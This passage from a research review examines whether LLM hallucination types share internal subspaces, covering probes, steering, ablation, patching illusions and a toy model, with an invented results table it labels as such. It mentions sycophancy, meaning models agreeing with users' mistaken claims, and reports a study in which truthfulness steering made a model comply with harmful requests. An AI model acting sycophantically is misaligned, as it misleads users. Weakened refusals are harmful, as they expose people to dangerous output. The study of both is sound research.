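Sharma and colleagues used the overlap score to compare whole subspaces instead of single directions. They did not study hallucination. They compared categories of refused requests, as well as five topics on which a model might agree with a user's mistaken claim or opinion: geography, history, mathematics, science and subjective questions. The table shows overlap scores averaged over the ten pairs of topics.

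| Model | Between factual topics | Between factual topics and opinions | Random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.0006 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.0005 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.0005 |

The subspaces for agreement about facts and agreement about opinions overlap far more than random subspaces do, but less than those for two factual topics. However, Sharma and colleagues make each comparison within a single behaviour, so they do not measure whether sycophancy and refusal overlap, or whether either overlaps with hallucination.

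Because they centre the difference vectors, their overlap scores reflect how the differences vary from prompt to prompt, while a transfer test mainly measures whether the average difference points the same way for both types. Two types of hallucination could therefore have a high overlap score and poor transfer, or the reverse.

When Sharma and colleagues removed the subspace for one category of refused request, the model's tendency to refuse changed by 3.1 to 5.0 units of log-probability on that category and by 3.0 to 4.7 on the others. Removing random subspaces changed it by 0.03 or less. The overlap scores only weakly predicted the effect on another category, with rank correlations of 0.46 in Llama, 0.31 in Mistral and 0.16 in Gemma.

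The effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma, removing the subspace for requests that violate a platform's policies lowered the preference for refusing harmful requests by 6.7, while removing the subspace for harmful requests lowered the preference for refusing policy violations by only 0.2. An overlap score is the same whichever subspace is taken first, so it can't predict this difference.

Near-zero overlap can be misleading, as in another dataset from Sharma and colleagues. In Gemma, the subspace for requests for sexual content had overlap scores of 0.10 or less with seven other categories, yet removing it lowered the model's preference for refusing requests in each of the seven by 3.7 to 4.0. This may be because Sharma and colleagues took out the directions related to the decision before measuring overlap, but left them in the subspaces they removed from the model. The categories may have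 shared a decision signal that the overlap scores excluded. The same could happen with hallucination if a researcher took out the directions for confidence or for a "yes" answer before measuring overlap, then edited the model with the original subspaces.

### One direction, several or a mixture

A single general direction would explain why probes transfer among Ying and colleagues' five kinds of statement, and why a direction found using science questions also works on history. It would also explain why removing either of Pang and colleagues' directions reduces both kinds of error. It can't easily explain why mathematics and biology probes fail elsewhere, or why probes can still be accurate after the general directions are removed. Noise and misplaced thresholds account for some failures of transfer, but they don't explain why a transferred probe has an AUROC of only 0.55 on sycophantic lies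 when a probe trained on such lies exceeds 0.95.

Entirely separate directions would explain these failures and the drop in AUROC on unseen datasets. They would also be compatible with successful pooled probes, which could be sums of separate directions. But they would not explain transfer between single datasets. A probe trained only on definitions could not have learned a separate direction for ethical statements, so its success on them requires a common or correlated signal. That signal might be something other than truth, such as how plausible or familiar a statement is. This would still be a common direction, but it would be less useful for detecting fluent, plausible hallucinations.

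Ying and colleagues think that directions of different generality coexist. This explains why transfer sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and their erasure experiments support it independently of the transfer results. But it fits almost any pattern of transfer, because each new success or failure can be assigned to a more general or a more specific direction. It therefore doesn't predict how much factuality and faithfulness have in common.

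These mixed results make it plausible that types of hallucination share some directions, but several suggest that the shared part may be small or depend on the cause of the error. A model might show a general signal of uncertainty both when it invents a date it doesn't know and when it adds an unsupported date to a summary. It might show no such signal when it overrides a passage with a confidently remembered fact, and when it repeats a user's mistake, its activations might resemble the sycophantic cases that ordinary truth probes miss. If so, a probe trained on factuality errors would detect some faithfulness errors well and others hardly at all. An average AUROC for all faithfulness errors would hide this difference, so researchers should report transfer separately for each cause of error.

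## Whether a shared subspace causes hallucination

When a probe transfers between datasets, some signal in the activations predicts more than one kind of false answer. But the model may not use that signal to produce its answers.

### Predicting, changing and ordinarily using

A toy model can separate three claims that are easy to confuse. Its activations have three numbers, $p$, $q$ and $r$, and its later layers compute the score

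$$s = 2q + r$$

The model gives a false answer when $s$ is positive. The activation is $(1, 0, 1)$ whenever the model hallucinates and $(-1, 0, -1)$ whenever it answers truthfully.

A probe on $p$ predicts hallucination perfectly, but editing $p$ changes nothing because no later layer uses it. The number $q$ is 0 on every prompt, so it can't predict hallucination, yet adding 1 to it raises a truthful run's score from −1 to 1 and makes the answer false. Only $r$ both varies with the error and produces it when the model runs without any edits.

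Steering adds a vector to the activations. In the toy model, steering works along both $q$ and $r$. A successful steering experiment therefore shows that later layers respond to a direction, but not that the direction matters on ordinary prompts.

Ablation removes what is already there. Removing $r$ brings every score to 0, while removing $p$ or $q$ has no effect. This is better evidence of what the model ordinarily uses. But a model can compensate for a missing component, so an ablation that has no effect doesn't prove that the component was unused. The replacement value matters too. If a coordinate lies between 8 and 10 on every prompt, setting it to 0 takes the activation far outside its normal range. Setting it to its average of 9 also removes the information but disturbs the activation much less.

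Activation patching copies a value from another run, so it inserts only values the model has computed. Copying $r$ from a hallucinated run into a truthful one makes the answer false, but copying $p$ or $q$ doesn't change the answer.

Can Huang makes the same distinction between reading activations and intervening on them, and treats a representation that predicts truth labels as only a candidate for an edit. Each of the three edits also needs a comparison with an equally large edit elsewhere, because a large enough change to the activations will alter almost any output.

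### A direction that also controls repetition

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) steered a model along the direction of a probe for faithfulness errors. A language model, called the observer, reads an article followed by a summary sentence, and the probe classifies the activation at the final full stop. A version of GPT-4.1 wrote the summary sentences, some with an invented detail. The probe reached F1 scores, which account for both missed errors and false alarms, of 0.97 and 0.99 on two sets of news articles. It reached 0.75 on short stories with a logical contradiction, such as a bald character going for a haircut.

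For the steering experiment, O'Neill and colleagues trained a probe on layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B and added its direction to the same layer once, as the model began to write a summary. They generated 128 summaries at each strength, and GPT-4.1 judged which ones contained a hallucination. At a strength of +60, 86% did, compared with 35% at −60. However, the repetition rate, which measures repeated phrases, was 84% at −60, compared with less than 5% at +60.

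If the repetition rate is the share of summaries that repeat themselves, only 16% of the summaries at −60 were not repetitive. Since 65% had no hallucination, at least three-quarters of those must have been repetitive. Repetitive text contains few new claims, so there are few places where a hallucination could occur.

The direction may therefore distinguish new text from repeated text. Another of their experiments supports this. They ran a probe on a million passages of unrelated text, and the lowest-scoring passages consistently contained repeated phrases, quotations or formulas, while the highest-scoring ones had no clear pattern.

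O'Neill and colleagues compare the steered summaries with unsteered ones. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the repetition comes from the size of the edit alone. They call their interventions ablation, but subtracting a fixed vector is steering in the opposite direction and can push an activation well past zero along the probe's direction.

In all three datasets, the feed-forward blocks of layers 7 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B raised the probe's score, and the block of layer 9 lowered it. This identifies which parts of the model write the signal. Finding out whether the model uses it would require tracing which later parts read it and what they do with it.

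### Ten suppressed concepts

In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) simultaneously edited several directions from a sparse autoencoder, which they call "concepts". Gemma 2B-IT, a small chat model, summarised 1,006 articles, and a separate model scored each summary from 0 (no hallucination) to 1. A linear method predicted 27% of the variance in scores for unseen articles from the concepts active at layer 11 while Gemma read them. At layer 18, its predictions were no better than chance.

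They then selected the ten of 16,384 concepts at layer 11 that mattered most to the prediction and set them to zero while the model processed its input. The average score for the 252 articles with the worst summaries fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

Part of this fall would probably have occurred with any edit that changed the summaries. Suresh and colleagues chose these articles because their first summaries scored badly, and a second summary of the same article will usually score closer to the average. Suppose the average over all articles were 0.5 (an invented figure) and the scores of two summaries of one article had a correlation of 0.54. The second summaries of the worst group would then average about $0.5 + 0.54 \times 0.41 = 0.72$, even if no concept were suppressed.

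The edit also replaces the original activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which is never exact. A good control would reconstruct the activation the same way but suppress ten other concepts that are about as active, with the change reported for all 1,006 articles.

The concepts come from the article, so they may describe texts that are hard to summarise. Akarlar's clusters had a similar limitation because they largely followed the kind of prompt. Suppressing such a concept might help the model, or it might make the article look simpler and the summary vaguer.

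### Recognising an entity

The evidence that a model ordinarily uses a direction is stronger for entity recognition. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found one direction that was active mostly on known names and another that was active mostly on unknown names, for all four kinds of entity.

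They then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities and counted how often it refused to answer for lack of information. Steering along the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to almost 100% for every kind of entity. It could also make the model decline to say where LeBron James was born. Steering along the known-entity direction slightly reduced refusals, and in one example it led the model to invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, a made-up player.

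These edits were about twice the length of the activation itself, far outside the normal range, so Ferrando and colleagues also tested ten random autoencoder directions at the same layer and strength for comparison. They also removed the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights, and refusals dropped sharply. The direction is active on unfamiliar names without any edit, and removing it changes what the model does, so the model probably relies on it when it declines to answer. However, the random directions were a control only for steering, not for the removal. Effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

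Declining to answer is only indirectly related to hallucination. Ferrando and colleagues detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, so they counted every other output as an answer, including fabrications, lucky guesses and nonsense. Most answers that weren't nonsense were probably fabrications, since the model had failed on every fact it was tested on.

The unknown-entity direction seems to interfere with recall. Steering along it reduced the attention of fact-retrieving heads to the entity's name. This may explain factual errors about obscure people. Summarising an article about such a person requires no recall, though, so the direction could have little to do with unfaithful summaries.

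### A signal with little influence on the answer

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, argue that models detect uncertainty reliably but that it barely affects their output. They compared 500 factual questions with 2,000 impossible ones, which lacked necessary information or contained a false premise. Their uncertainty direction runs from the average activation for factual questions to the average for impossible ones. They report that the two groups are easy to separate, but that movement along this direction has only a weak effect on the output.

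The first half of this claim is well supported, except that impossible questions may also be worded differently. The second half is harder to measure. The test of how the output responds adds a vector of length 0.001, a size chosen with the precision of 16-bit numbers in mind. In Llama-3.1-8B, activations have an average length of about 18.5 and 4,096 entries, so a typical entry is about 0.29 and changes by about 0.000016. Half-precision numbers near 0.29 are about 0.00024 apart. If the model stores its activations in this format, rounding would erase most of the change, whatever the vector's direction.

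Their figures for output confidence are also mixed. Confidence on questions that often lead to hallucinations was almost the same as on factual questions in Qwen2.5-7B (0.244 versus 0.251) and Qwen3-32B (0.266 versus 0.269). In Llama-3.1-8B it was about half as high (0.024 versus 0.047), so some of the uncertainty seems to reach that model's output.

Ruscio and Thompson also find that activations for uncertain inputs have two to three times the local dimensionality of those for factual inputs. Near the boundary between the two groups, they often break into more than 100 pieces instead of forming one "I don't know" region. This would count against a compact subspace shared by all hallucinations. But the number of pieces depends on the distance at which points count as connected, and the 2,000 impossible questions may be more varied than the 500 factual ones.

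In one of their interventions, a classifier estimates from the activations how likely the input is to be uncertain, and the model's score for a word such as "unsure" is raised in proportion to that estimate. This restored refusals, which shows that the activations contain the information needed for a refusal. But the researchers built the connection from that information to the output themselves. Like adding to $q$ in the toy model, the intervention shows one way to produce the output but doesn't show what caused the original errors.

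These results are compatible with those of Ferrando and colleagues. The interventions used base versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, whereas their entity directions controlled refusals in chat models. Chat training may connect an existing uncertainty signal to refusals, as they suggest for their own directions.

In a later version of their work, Ruscio and Thompson study the narrower question of why the first word fragment of a factual answer is wrong. In eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they raised the support for the correct fragment at the last step to the level typical of the model's successes. This corrected the fragment in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with less than 1% for a random change of equal size, but only 31% to 38% of the full answers were right. The edit requires knowing the correct answer, and they say it doesn't identify the main cause of the errors.

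That version also includes a patching experiment with a good control. It used questions that the model answered correctly in one phrasing and wrongly in another. Copying the activation at a late layer from the successful phrasing into the failing one corrected the first fragment of the answer in 56% to 89% of cases. In the control, copying from a successful answer to a different question did so in 0% to 12%. The activation therefore carried something specific to the fact, not just a general state of answering well. However, the experiment copied the whole activation, as Akarlar's patches did, so the result can't be attributed to any small subspace.

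An earlier draft reported that raising the support for the correct fragment almost never worked in Qwen2.5-3B, but its code normalised the final activation twice. In the corrected analysis, which also changed the prompts, the edit worked on 91% of failures. When an intervention fails, the first thing to check is whether the editing code reproduces the model's original outputs when the edit is set to zero.

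### Patching through a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* by Makelov, Lange and Nanda shows that patching a subspace can be misleading evidence that the model ordinarily uses it, even though patching inserts values the model has computed. A patch may change the output as if it had changed a feature, while working through a pathway that is normally dormant.

The first two numbers of the toy model are enough to produce this illusion. $p$ varies with hallucination but affects nothing, while $q$ affects the score but never varies. The direction halfway between their axes is $v = (0.71, 0.71, 0)$. The hallucinated activation $(1, 0, 1)$ has a component of 0.71 along $v$, and the truthful one has −0.71. Patching the hallucinated component into the truthful run adds $1.41v = (1, 1, 0)$.

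| Part patched into the truthful run | Activation afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| $p$ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| $q$ | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| $p$ and $q$ together | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Component along $v$ | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
| $r$ | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching along $v$ sets $q$ to 1, although $q$ is 0 in both runs. This change gives exactly the same score as patching $r$, the real cause.

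Ablation fails in the same way. Removing the component along $v$ from the hallucinated run gives $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$ and a score of 0, and doing the same to the truthful run also gives a score of 0. Ablating $r$ would give the same scores, so agreement between patching and ablation doesn't rule out the illusion.

In the table, patching the whole plane of $p$ and $q$ has no effect, even though patching one line within it does. A researcher can therefore check a candidate direction by splitting it into a part that varies between hallucinated and truthful runs and a part that affects the output, then patching each part alone. If neither patch changes the output, the direction probably combines a signal that doesn't affect the output with a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

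The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction with the strongest effect, because the search can select any combination that produces a strong effect. A direction taken from the average difference between runs contains no $q$ in this example, since $q$ doesn't differ. High-variance directions may have the opposite problem and consist mostly of numbers like $p$.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet Makelov et al.'s definition of an illusion, so the definition would rule out explanations that its own proponents accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how the earlier experiments trained and evaluated their subspaces, but they credit the examples with advancing the field.

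Whether a pathway counts as "dormant" depends on the prompts tested. If $q$ is 0 for every question about cities but large for questions about people, a test on cities alone would wrongly classify a working pathway as unused. The toy example shows that the illusion is possible, but it doesn't show that any particular result is an illusion. Makelov and colleagues accept subspace patching but ask for additional evidence that the model uses the patched subspace. Testing the subspace's parts separately on varied prompts would provide some of that evidence.

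### Joint gains without a common cause of error

An edit can also produce a real drop in both types of hallucination without addressing why the answers were false. The simplest way is by making answers shorter. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with five claims has a 23% chance. Halving the length therefore nearly halves the share of hallucinated answers, for both open questions and summaries, without making any claim more reliable.

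Refusals have the same effect. If the unknown-entity direction makes a model decline nearly every question about obscure entities, the model will produce almost no false statements about them, even though it has no more correct information than before. Some of the gains in Pang and colleagues' experiments likewise came from "Uncertain" answers. General disruption of the model can also look like an improvement, as it did with Gemma-2-2B's repetitive summaries.

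Such cases are hard to spot because papers often don't distinguish detecting hallucinations from estimating uncertainty. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 23% made the distinction. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should make it, but only 4 said their own work did.

Editing a model to be more truthful can also make it refuse fewer harmful requests. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on wrong answers to TruthfulQA, with an update small enough to act along a single direction. Steering away from that direction raised accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions from 14.4% to 26.1%. But at that strength the model complied with most harmful requests in two safety tests, after refusing nearly all of them before. With weaker steering it still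 refused nearly all of them, but accuracy rose only to 15.6%. Two other truthfulness edits, ITI and TruthX, also weakened refusals.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose overlapping attention heads as the explanation. They switched off heads one at a time and measured how the probabilities of true and false answers changed, then did the same for refusals and harmful answers. Several heads affected both sets of probabilities. When they intervened on the top 20 overlapping heads, the model refused far less often.

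This shows that those heads matter for refusing, but not that the gain in truthfulness passes through them. Heads that do both jobs may also use a separate direction for each. A comparison with 20 random heads from the same layers would help. The trade-off could also come from a general increase in willingness to answer, which would make the model more informative on TruthfulQA and more compliant with harmful requests without changing what it represents as true.

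For these reasons, Can Huang recommends separately measuring faithfulness, factual correctness, informativeness and the share of questions answered. A single hallucination rate combines all four.

### A test of the shared part

A direct test would divide the two hallucination subspaces into a shared part, a part specific to factuality and a part specific to faithfulness, and remove each in turn. The researcher would estimate each subspace from at least two datasets in matching formats and reserve other prompts for the test. The directions with the smallest principal angles between the subspaces form the shared part. Projecting it out of each subspace leaves the two specific parts. All three parts should have the same number of dimensions, say three, and the researcher should fix the layer and the rank in advance.

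The test also requires random subspaces that capture as much variance as the shared part. A subspace drawn at random from the full activation space captures far too little variance, which was the weakness of the random vectors in SPACE's ablations. The researcher can construct a matched subspace by expressing the shared directions in coordinates along the principal components of ordinary activations, then reversing the signs of randomly chosen coordinates, using the same choice for every direction.

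If the variances along two principal components are 9 and 4, the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ has a variance of $0.36 \times 9 + 0.64 \times 4 = 5.8$. Flipping the sign of its second coordinate gives $(0.6, -0.8)$, which has the same variance but a cosine of only −0.28 with the original. If a shared direction lies almost entirely along one principal component, flipping signs leaves it on nearly the same line, so no good control of this kind exists. The shared direction is then hard to distinguish from a dominant direction of ordinary activations.

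Each removal replaces the component with its average, so the captured variance equals the average squared size of the edit. The researcher then records false answers of both types, abstentions, correct answers, answer length and performance on an unrelated general test. The numbers in the next table are invented. They are percentages of questions, except for the general test score, which is out of 100.

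| Part removed | Factuality: false | Factuality: abstained | Factuality: correct | Faithfulness: false | Faithfulness: abstained | Faithfulness: correct | General test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Shared | 28 | 25 | 47 | 19 | 24 | 57 | 69 |
| Factuality only | 33 | 11 | 56 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Faithfulness only | 40 | 10 | 50 | 24 | 11 | 65 | 70 |
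| Matched random | 39 | 11 | 50 | 30 | 11 | 59 | 69 |

In this invented case, removing the shared part reduces hallucination more than any other edit. False factual answers fall by 12 points and unfaithful answers by 11, while removing random subspaces has almost no effect. But factual abstentions rise by 15 points and correct answers fall by 3, so the model abstains more without becoming more accurate. The cause shared by the two types is a tendency to answer without support. Only the two type-specific edits replace hallucinated answers with correct ones, and each works only on its own type.

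The totals don't determine how the answers to individual questions changed. It may be that 12 points of false answers and 3 points of correct answers became abstentions. It may also be that 5 points of false answers became correct and 7 became abstentions, while 8 points of correct answers became abstentions. Both cases give the factuality figures in the table, but false answers were corrected only in the second. To tell which happened, the researcher has to compare the answers question by question.

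Selective caution can still be useful. The edit lowers the share of false answers among the factual questions the model answers from 44% (40 of 90) to 37% (28 of 75). The fair baseline is the unedited model, set to decline its least confident answers until it abstains as often as the edited model. If this baseline answers 27% of all questions falsely, the edit is no better than a simple threshold on the model's output probabilities.

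If the shared part were a common cause of the errors themselves, the table would look different. Removing it might still reduce false factual answers to 28%, but with abstentions at 10% and correct answers at 62%, and faithfulness would show a similar pattern. Answer length and scores on the general test should barely change.

Even that result would not separate the second claim from the third, because an ablation can act through a dormant pathway, one the model does not ordinarily use. The researcher could then take two phrasings of the same question, one that the model answers correctly and one that it answers falsely, and swap only the shared part of the activations between the two runs. If the model ordinarily uses this part, the swap should make the true answer false and correct the false one, while swapping a matched random part should do neither. The most specific prediction is that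 patching also works across types of hallucination. Copying the shared values from a run in which the model invents a fact into a run in which it summarises a passage correctly should make the summary unfaithful.
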